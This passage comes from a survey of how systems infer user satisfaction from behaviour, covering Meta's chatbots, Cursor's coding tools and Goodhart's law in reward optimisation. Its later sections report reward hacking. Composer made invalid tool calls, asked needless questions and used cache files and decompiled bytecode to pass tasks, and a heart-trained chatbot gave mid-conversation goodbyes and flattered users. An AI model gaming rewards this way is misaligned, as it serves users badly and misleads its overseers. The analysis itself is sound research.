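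Annotators' labels matched users' own yes-or-no replies in 97.4% of 4,729 exchanges, but most replies were positive, and even random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 88% of the time. Alexa also couldn't ask for feedback when a user interrupted it or told it to stop, which is when people are most likely to be dissatisfied. For those exchanges, the system has to rely on annotators' guesses.

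Park and colleagues also list signals for particular tasks, but leave them for later work. A song that plays for 30 seconds could count as a success, as could a route that the driver doesn't change within 15 seconds. For bookings, they suggest a confirmation with no cancellation in the next five minutes. This is a better cue than the confirmation alone because it excludes bookings that a traveller cancels after noticing a wrong date straight away. It still misses problems she discovers that night, such as a nightclub under her room.

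### Satisfaction with AI overviews

Newer studies use a large language model for much of the work of inferring satisfaction, because it can process the request, the answer and a description of the user's behaviour together. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried this on AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above ordinary results.

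The old signals become ambiguous here. Suppose someone reads the overview, clicks an ordinary result below it and stays there for over 30 seconds. By the traditional rule, the search went well. But they may have needed that page because the overview failed, or the overview may have answered their question and made them curious about something else.

Wang and colleagues collected two sets of data, both labelled by the users themselves. In a laboratory study, 31 participants made 554 searches and rated each overview from 1 to 5. The larger set has 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who rated overviews the same way in a pop-up questionnaire and ticked reasons such as "Too Verbose". Each search comes with about four records of behaviour: how long the overview and the other results were on screen, what the user clicked, and what she searched for next.

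The STaRS system has a language model interpret each piece of behaviour separately. The model writes down what the behaviour probably means and marks it as a sign of satisfaction, a sign of dissatisfaction or neutral. It predicts the rating only after doing this for every piece.

On the larger data set, Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model to infer satisfaction from behaviour. A larger model first attempted each training case several times. The researchers kept the attempts that matched the user's actual rating and took the majority interpretation of each behaviour among them. They then kept only the behaviours whose removal changed the larger model's estimate by at least one point. They rewarded the small model for coming close to the user's rating and for agreeing with these interpretations. The system did best when agreement counted more than five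 times as much as closeness to the rating, although no human had checked the interpretations.

The final test used 1,318 searches, none of them by users in the training data. Some of the results were:

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in points | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check that the overview is grounded in its sources (TruLens) | 0.03 | 1.87 | 0.08 |
| Automatic check that the overview is relevant to the query (TruLens) | 0.32 | 1.49 | 0.08 |
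| Reading-time rule | 0.29 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| Random forest, a standard statistical model, on behaviour and answer quality | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| STaRS | 0.46 | 1.08 | 0.26 |

Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a method identifies each of the five ratings, giving rare ratings as much weight as common ones.

STaRS scores best in every column, but its predictions aren't very good. Its correlation of 0.46 means they account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and an average error of 1.08 points is large on a five-point scale. On macro-F1, it barely beats a simple rule about reading time. It also outputs a single rating, not a probability, so an assistant that should stop only when the probability is above 94% could not use it without further work.

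The reasons it gives are less reliable still. Wang and colleagues compared its interpretations with the reasons users had ticked, and in 656 of the 1,318 cases it had identified none of them. One search shows why this is hard. A user looked up "Conference poster layout", viewed the overview for 43 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. A version of the system trained without the rewards for interpretation attributed the long viewing time to the overview being thorough, and the new search to its having missed the point. The full system's interpretation was that the overview was too long, which matched the reason the user had ticked, "Too Verbose".

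Behaviour helps predict satisfaction. When the researchers had an untrained large model predict the ratings, removing the behaviour data from its input lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35. Removing the text of the overview lowered it about as much, to 0.36, and in the laboratory data the text mattered far more.

The first row of the table gives reason to doubt that satisfied users are well informed. Other tools that check whether an overview is faithful to its sources had similarly weak correlations with satisfaction, below 0.1. The tools make mistakes, which would weaken any real relationship. But most searchers probably don't check the sources, so an unsupported overview can satisfy them as easily as a supported one. A later section deals with ratings that people give before they know the outcome.

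### Two systems in one user

All of these methods treat behaviour as a noisy sign of satisfaction. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that more data and better models may not bring the estimate closer to the truth, because people often do things that they don't want to do. For example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that he loves them and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. In Heathwood's terms, the guest wants the chips in the behavioural sense, but a host with a perfect record of what he ate would still serve him badly.

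Their model describes someone scrolling through a platform's posts or videos. She has an impulsive part, "system 1", and a reflective part, "system 2", and the model counts only system 2's preferences as what she really wants. Three numbers describe the content:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as she is still interested.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants to continue.
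- *p* is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Each item also costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. A visit has two phases. In the first she gets what she came for. It lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each gives her a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Then system 2 has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W* and gives her nothing. So the expected length of a visit and its expected benefit to her are:

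- Length: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Benefit: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second phase adds to the length and subtracts from the benefit. System 2 can foresee all this, and if the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit at all. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, making the content more moreish has the following effect:

| Moreishness *p* | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Length of visit | Net benefit |
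|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform measured only the length of visits, its measurements would keep improving until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, visits are longest at the setting where the user's benefit is zero.

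Long visits can also be a good sign. If the platform keeps *p* at 0 and raises *q* from 0.8 to 0.9, the average visit grows from 5 items to 10 and the benefit from 10 to 20. If it instead keeps *q* at 0.8 and raises *p* to 5/6, the average visit also grows to 10 items, but the benefit falls to 5. The platform therefore can't tell from the average length of a visit which change it has made.

Moreish content can sometimes benefit the user. Suppose that items which hook system 1 more strongly are also more enjoyable for system 2, so that *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The user is then best off when *p* is about 0.55, with a benefit of 11.5. A platform that maximises visit length would raise *p* to about 0.94, where visits last nearly 20 items and give her no benefit.

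People can also stay longer but benefit less without acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos, for example, can keep someone watching because it takes longer to give her what one short video would have given. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the content with the longest visits is worse for the user than the best content available, it must either be more moreish or make the user search longer because each item is worth less. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items are worth about the same, maximising the length of visits is nearly as good as maximising benefit.

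The platform in this model wants only to make the user happy, but it fails because it infers what she wants from her behaviour. The argument depends on the assumption that system 2's preferences are what the user really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this assumption rather than prove it, and someone could object that an evening of mindless videos is sometimes exactly what a tired person wants. However, they cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media, and those people were no less happy, with some happier. That is hard to explain if all the time people spend on social media reflects what they want.

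### What it costs users to steer

Users could change their behaviour if it misleads the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worthwhile. In its model, the user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to start on an item, the impulsive system 1 decides how long to stay, and the algorithm recommends whatever is expected to hold the user longest. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If she lets those songs play, the algorithm will recommend more of them.

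If each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to her and each of the singer's songs is worth 8, she gets 8 every time by always accepting the singer. If she refuses once and the algorithm switches to calm music, she gets nothing now and 10 every time after that. If she discounts each later step by a factor γ, refusing is better only when 10γ is greater than 8, so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than 5 steps. In general, if *a* is the value of the tempting item and *b* the value of the better one, she has to look ahead more than *b*/(*b* − *a*) steps. With songs worth 9 instead of 8, that would be 10 steps. A user who plans less far ahead keeps accepting the tempting item, and her total loss grows with every session.

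The requirement applies when the algorithm's initial prediction for her favors the singer because most other users like such songs. If enough people share her taste, the algorithm starts with calm music and she has nothing to correct.

Shirali also finds that a small button for showing disinterest helps, even though pressing it is a nuisance and gives the user no direct benefit. It works because it lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without giving up the music. If pressing it lowers her utility by 1 and the singer's songs hold her twice as long as calm music, the horizon she needs drops from 5 steps to 3.5. These results assume idealised users who know what each item is worth to them, and an algorithm that already knows how each type of user behaves. Real users would first have to find out that refusing a song changes what comes next.

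### Asking people instead

A platform can survey some of its users and train a model to predict how the others would have answered, rather than how they will behave. The Alexa model that predicts yes or no and STaRS both work this way, using behaviour as evidence of what people would say. If long visits are associated with regret, such a model can learn to rate content lower when visits are long.

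Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, and Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that a platform could rely on them alone. They suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a fair guide. A platform could ask people after a visit how happy they are with the time they spent, then compare their answers with the visit's length. When *p* equals *q*, each extra item is equally likely to belong to the wanted or the unwanted phase, so it adds *v*/2 − *W* on average, and longer visits are better for the user only if *v* is more than twice *W*. If *p* is higher than *q*, very long visits are mostly driven by system 1, and the benefit falls beyond some length. So if reported satisfaction rises with visit length and then drops, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish.

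A platform can also ask people how much time they wanted to spend. If someone wanted to see 5 items and the logs show 14, the platform can infer a moreishness of 0.9 from the 9 unwanted items. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this unwanted time, since it is zero for someone who never visits. In the case above where moreish items are also more enjoyable, the user is best off with about one unwanted item per visit.

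The method assumes that users answer the survey honestly and that their answers are noisy estimates of how much the visit was worth to system 2. But reported satisfaction can say little about actual satisfaction, as with the traveller who tapped five stars to get her receipt. Users who answer at the end of a visit have also only just stopped scrolling, and may feel differently the next morning.

People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Alexa collected no answers from users who cut it off, and STaRS was trained only on answers from people who filled in a pop-up. Someone who quit a platform because it wasted her time won't fill in a survey at the end of a visit, which is one reason to count how many people still use the platform as well as how long they stay.

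## Training a system on predicted satisfaction

Search engines and voice assistants use predictors that look at what a person does after getting an answer. A predictor used for training has to score replies that nobody has reacted to, including drafts that no user will ever see, so its only inputs are the conversation so far and the reply itself. Developers fit this predictor, called a reward model, to past replies and users' reactions to them, and then train the system on its scores, as in RLHF. Meta has published results from two chatbots built with such predictors, and the software company Cursor has described how it trains its coding tools directly on users' reactions.

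### A heart on one reply in a thousand

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the chatbot on these hearts. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, but the chatbot has enough users for that to provide useful data, and a heart is easy to interpret. New users who hearted a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and people who give hearts may have been keener on the chatbot from the start.

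Han and colleagues labelled a million replies as hearted or not and trained a classifier to estimate the probability of a heart. They oversampled hearted replies to 10% of the data. This distorts the probabilities, as with Kim and colleagues' balanced clicks. If a model is calibrated on that mixture, a score of 50% corresponds to a true chance of about 0.9%. The error matters less when the score is used only to rank replies.

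Another drawback of hearts is that hearted and unhearted replies come from different conversations, whereas in ordinary RLHF people often compare two replies to the same prompt. To measure the effect, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair and labelled the other as good or bad. A model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs.

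Given one hearted and one unhearted reply at random, the heart classifier scores the hearted one higher 85% of the time. That figure may overstate how well it judges replies, because hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional chats with the AI, and a classifier can do well just by recognising the kind of conversation. A second test rules this out by keeping the prompts fixed. Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the classifier's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried each version on real users.

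This is good evidence for prediction. A system that waited for a heart would get feedback on one reply in a thousand, while the classifier gives an estimate for every reply, which Meta can use before a release to predict whether hearts are likely to go up or down. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to score well on the classifier.

### Turning up the weight

Han and colleagues then trained a chatbot using the heart classifier together with two reward models based on experts' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In each round, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made replies like it more likely. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting chatbots, each of which received at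 least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
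| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The classifier's average scores rose by 18% and 33%. Real hearts rose by somewhat less, from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 and 1,280, so the absolute gains are small. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same person may have sent many of them.

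Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a model trained on comparisons, so only the differences between them are meaningful. By the standard formula for such models, a difference of 0.25 means that the original chatbot's reply would win about 56% of comparisons with a reply from the chatbot trained with the larger weight. A difference of 0.07 means it would win about 52% against the one trained with the smaller weight. The smaller weight therefore did little damage to helpfulness, while the larger one did noticeable but not dramatic damage.

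People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the classifier gives refusals low scores. This probably explains the slight rise in safety violations. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the safety model to counteract the effect.

The replies changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The classifier was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, which limits how far the result applies to the traveller. A classifier trained on hearts might help an assistant tell her about her booking in a friendlier way, but it would be little use for checking whether the hotel is near the venue.

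### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained chatbot answered nearly every time with a goodbye. In another, a user greeted a heart-trained chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions were also about half as likely as the original to end a reply with a question.

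In the training data, hearts were concentrated on the last reply, because people often give one as they leave to close a conversation on a friendly note. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. In those conversations, the farewell was a response to the user's decision to leave. The classifier learned only that farewells and hearts go together, so its score partly reflected a cue for endings. When the chatbot was trained to raise that score, it began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, where the wording no longer corresponded to a satisfied user who was about to leave.

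The training set-up allowed needless farewells. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, and on the ordinary chat prompts set aside for hearts, the heart classifier's score alone determined which of the four candidates was chosen. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point, but nothing on those prompts marked down a farewell for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would reward a goodbye to somebody who is leaving but not to somebody who has just said hello.

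Most of the 28% rise in hearts must have come from something other than farewells, presumably the warmer tone. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those extra replies kept the doubled chance of a heart, hearts would rise by about 2%, which is a rough upper estimate. Closings that don't use the word would add something to this. The rise in hearts is therefore mostly a real reaction by users, not an artefact of the goodbyes. But hearts can't show whether people were better served by a chatbot that was warmer, less helpful and less inclined to ask them anything.

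### Characters that people want to keep talking to

Meta's second system runs AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal is engagement. Nie and colleagues measure its breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and its depth (how much they use them if they use them at all). Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive scroller is a reason not to equate either measure with satisfaction, and engagement and satisfaction could easily differ for these characters.

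The main reward came from models trained on annotators' choices between two replies. Nie and colleagues also tried to predict five reactions by users, and kept two of the predictors: the chance that the user would send another message within ten minutes, and the chance of a thumbs-up. In a small study, these two agreed well with the annotator-based model. Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable for direct training, because of four biases:

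- **Late thumbs.** Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the system asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. The predictor therefore scores wordy answers above questions.
- **Endings.** Thumbs-up, like hearts, collect at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and compliments. A system trained on them learns to flatter, a problem that a later section takes up.
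- **Type of conversation.** The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images. The predictor can score well by detecting which kind of conversation it has been given.
- **Earlier mood.** If the user was already pleased a few messages ago, the predictor gives too much weight to that and too little to the latest reply.

Suppose the hotel assistant asks the traveller which of two hotels with similar names she means. Asking lets the assistant book the right hotel, but she gives a thumbs-up only to the booking. If a predictor were trained on her ratings and the assistant were trained on its predictions, the assistant would learn to skip the question and guess.

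Before releasing a new version, Nie and colleagues measured its win rate, which is how often their reward models scored its reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% under the reward model for public conversations but 43.7% under the one for internal test conversations. When real users tried it, breadth was flat (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model's scores were no longer reliable. They now treat a gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep both below 65%.

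The next three versions did well under this rule, but the rule is based on a single clear failure among eight releases. It is also unclear exactly what users disliked. Emoji use had jumped, and Nie and colleagues reduced it afterwards, but the jump began with version 11, which had increased depth by 18.2%. Such habits also don't always come from the reward. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because it imitated emojis from earlier in each conversation.

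The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply in 61% of live test chats from that period, but in only 50–51% of chats from the following three months, which is roughly chance. Retraining on each new batch of data restored its accuracy. Such a predictor needs a steady supply of new judgements, and a cost comparison with a fixed cue should include the cost of collecting them.

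### Ranking instead of direct training

After version 12, Nie and colleagues kept the predictors of user reactions but limited their role. For each prompt, they pick the most suitable of several models, have it write a number of candidate replies, and use the predictors to help rank them. If the best candidate scores high enough, the next version is trained to imitate it. The predictors can therefore only help choose among replies that existing models would write anyway, much like picking the best-scoring hotel from five options instead of searching a hundred thousand listings.

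Ranking has only a mild effect if it isn't repeated too often. Han and colleagues also picked the best of just four replies each time, but they did so over roughly 10,000 training steps. Each step started from a chatbot that earlier steps had already shifted, and the accumulated shift was enough to produce the goodbyes.

A team that writes push notifications for videos came to a similar decision. *PushGen* (2025) reports that people are much more likely to tap a notification that mentions a pop idol or a specific number. A language model trained hard on predicted taps can learn to add such details even when they aren't in the video. The developers therefore use their reward model to choose between finished notifications, and have put off reinforcement learning until they can add checks on the content.

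These decisions support a limited use of prediction. The teams found the predictors good enough to choose between replies but didn't trust them as a training objective. However, Nie and colleagues changed many things between versions, so the recovery after version 12 can't be credited to ranking alone.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Cursor announced a version trained on whether users accepted or ignored suggestions. The results below are Cursor's own figures, and the sources that report them don't mention any outside verification.

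A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the feature should sometimes stay silent. A separate predictor can block suggestions people are unlikely to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had such a filter in 2022. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%, and they guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

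Cursor instead built the threshold into the reward. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. For any other threshold *t*, the designer can set the reward to 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection, which makes the average *p* − *t*. The hotel assistant's choice has the same form, since stopping beats checking by 16*p* − 15, or 16(*p* − 15/16).

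Cursor shows suggestions to users, records what they do, and adjusts the model so that choices that received more reward become more likely. Nobody gives the model an explicit estimate of *p*. Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms some internal estimate of whether *p* is above the threshold, but they don't test this. The reward they use in practice is more complicated because it also depends on the size of the suggestion.

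The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users would have ignored nearly all of the suggestions that disappeared. This fits the argument for prediction, because a simple cue such as "the programmer has stopped typing" would trigger a suggestion whether or not there was enough information for a good guess. Acceptance is still an early sign of satisfaction, though, because a programmer can accept a line and delete it a minute later.

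### A coding agent that learns from its users

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, takes on whole tasks, such as adding a feature, and its developers look for evidence of satisfaction in what users do afterward. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures. The first is the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after a set time. The second is a language model's judgment, from the user's next message, of whether she was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error report was not.

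Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains on such reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from conversations with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fresh enough to avoid the staleness Nie and colleagues saw in their reward models. Daily Dose of DS, a data science site that dates the announcement to March 2026, gives edits that users keep and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of the rewards.

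In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. The extra speed alone could have made some users less irritable. If kept edits and follow-ups were also part of the reward, the test shows that training improved the measures it optimized, but is weaker evidence about satisfaction in general.

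Jackson and colleagues also describe two reward hacks. In one, Composer exploited how Cursor handled "tool calls", which an agent uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so the example could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

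In the second hack, the agent avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so the agent couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Without a correction, the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases the agent had found a way to score zero when its expected score was negative. Tab also scores zero for showing nothing, and this works as intended because programmers want no suggestion when the guess is poor. But someone who has asked an agent for a feature doesn't want no response or a broken command, so there the zero score was a loophole.

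Training Meta's chatbots on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions, and Nie and colleagues expected a thumbs-up reward to discourage clarifying questions. Cursor's agent, by contrast, asked too many. None of these rewards measured whether a question was worth asking, so training moved the number of questions in whichever direction raised the reward. A good satisfaction predictor would have to score a question by how much it improves the final result, a problem covered in the section on uncertainty about the user.

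Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a cheating model just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will react badly, so each hack amounts to a bug report. They add that a higher reward means a better model *if* the reward captures what users want. That is a large condition, because users can only react to what they notice, and a security hole in code that otherwise runs well may stay in the project for years as a "kept edit". The two hacks also came from the way Cursor turned reactions into numbers, and it was the company's monitoring that revealed the excess questions.

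### Hacks without a satisfaction predictor

Training on a plain cue, such as a passed test, can also lead to reward hacking. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mostly describes training in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code and extra rewards for style and communication. For a later model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial tasks in which the agent must rebuild a feature deleted from a project, with tests to verify the result. Cursor reports two cases that it considers reward hacking. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the interface of another developer's software.

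Reward hacking therefore isn't an argument against prediction alone. It appears when training optimizes hard for a measure, whether a test or an estimate of what people will like. The two fail differently, since the heart classifier's scores rose with friendliness, which doesn't help a system pass a test. However, users' reactions contain evidence about things that no test covers. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, writes that comparisons on live users catch output that an automatic grader marks as correct but that works less well for developers.

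Jain says Cursor watches several measures and looks for consistent movement across them instead of maximising one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds a similar idea into the predictor, which estimates several future behaviours instead of a single positive reaction. With Meta's chatbot, such a predictor might have shown hearts going up while the chance of another message went down, and its developers could have rewarded the rise and penalised the drop. They would still have had to decide which behaviours are good, since a conversation that ends early may mean that the chatbot cut the user off or that she got what she needed.

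Even a clear gain in an A/B test needs careful interpretation, because users change along with the system. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people's prompts depend on the answers they got earlier, so a model can score better just by leading people to send prompts that suit it, even if it handles no given prompt better. If programmers learn that an agent handles large changes badly and ask it only for small ones, more of its edits will survive. The effect can also hide progress. A model that has improved at one kind of task will show no gain until users discover this and start asking for it, and a week-long test like Meta's may end before they do.

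## Why stronger optimisation separates prediction from preference

Developers check a satisfaction predictor's accuracy on outputs like the ones it learned from. A system that searches for high scores moves away from such outputs because it tends to pick ones the predictor overrates. Meta's heart classifier ranked ordinary replies well, yet a chatbot trained on its scores said goodbye to users at the start of conversations. How much the user loses depends on the predictor's errors and how hard the system searches.

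### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates it with colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could breed and supply more tails.

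Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, because the score is inexact. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches outputs unlike those developers tested the score on, where the earlier relationship between score and goal may not hold. Both can affect a satisfaction predictor even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Causal Goodhart arises when someone's intervention breaks the link between the score and the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by editing them. A system that influences its raters does something similar, as a later section explains. Adversarial Goodhart requires other parties with their own goals, such as a hotel that buys fake reviews.

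### The best of a hundred hotels

Suppose an assistant predicts how much each hotel listing is worth to a traveller, and each prediction equals the true value plus an error. True value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are then right on average and have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The assistant picks the best-scoring of 100 listings. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. But a high score is partly quality and partly luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for this case, where *V* is the true value, *X* is the error and *s* is the score:

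E[*V* | score = *s*] = *s* · Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

Both variances are 1, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, about 1.77. This gap between score and true value is called the optimizer's curse, and it grows with the number of listings searched. With five listings, the winner has an expected score of 1.64 and an expected true value of 0.82. With 100,000, these rise to 6.20 and 3.10. The traveller still benefits from every extra listing, because it raises the winner's expected true value.

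Halving every score fixes this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes". Halving doesn't change the ranking, so the assistant picks the same hotel. But the halved scores are calibrated, even for the top-scoring hotel, so the assistant now has a sound estimate to compare with a stopping threshold. This works only if the calibration holds at extreme scores, where there is the least evidence to check it, since only about six listings in a thousand have an original score above 3.55.

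### Rare, large errors

Now suppose that one listing in a thousand also has fake reviews that raise its score by 10, whatever the hotel is like. Someone testing the predictor on a few hundred listings might never meet one. Searching changes the odds:

| Listings searched | Winner's true value, ordinary errors only | Winner's true value, with fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
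| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 1.77 |

A thousand listings have a 63% chance of including at least one fake, and if they do, the assistant almost always picks a fake. The traveller is therefore worse off than if the assistant had searched only a hundred. Among 100,000 listings there are about a hundred fakes, and the assistant in effect picks the best of them, so the traveller's outcome partly recovers. It recovers only because all the fakes are overrated by the same amount. If larger searches keep turning up rarer listings with still larger errors, the outcome may never recover.

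Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a precise version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Suppose the error is independent of true value and has a tail of roughly this kind, and that true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the assistant demands ever higher scores, the expected true value of what it accepts falls back to the average of all listings, the same as if it had picked at random. This happens because a huge score can come from either a very good hotel with a large error or one enormous error alone, and under heavy tails the enormous error is far more likely.

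If the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and there is no upper limit on how good a hotel can be, expected true value instead keeps rising with the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

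Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of real reward models' score distributions. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 replies from a small chatbot, and the distributions were mostly close to normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found no enormous scores. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only two fairly small reward models and could search only a small fraction of the possible texts.

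Even with light-tailed errors, more search may not keep finding better options if the errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, a predictor is exactly right about very good and very bad options but noisy about those in the middle. Its errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value. The highest scores still go mostly to middling options, so the true value of the top-scoring option eventually stops improving as the search continues.

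A predictor that outputs a probability of satisfaction can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its scores lie between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. A bounded score would not protect the traveller from the fake reviews, though, because a predictor that gives every fake a probability of 0.99 still ranks them at the top.

### Searching less, and asking several predictors

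A simple remedy is to stop at the first listing that looks good enough. If the assistant takes the first one that scores at least 2, it looks at about 13 on average. The hotels it accepts have an average true value of 1.30, compared with 0.97 when it takes the best of a thousand, and only 1.3% of them are fakes. So a stopping threshold limits optimisation pressure as well as saving effort, provided it isn't set so high that only fakes can reach it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises. With all of them, the traveller misses some gains when the predictor is sound.

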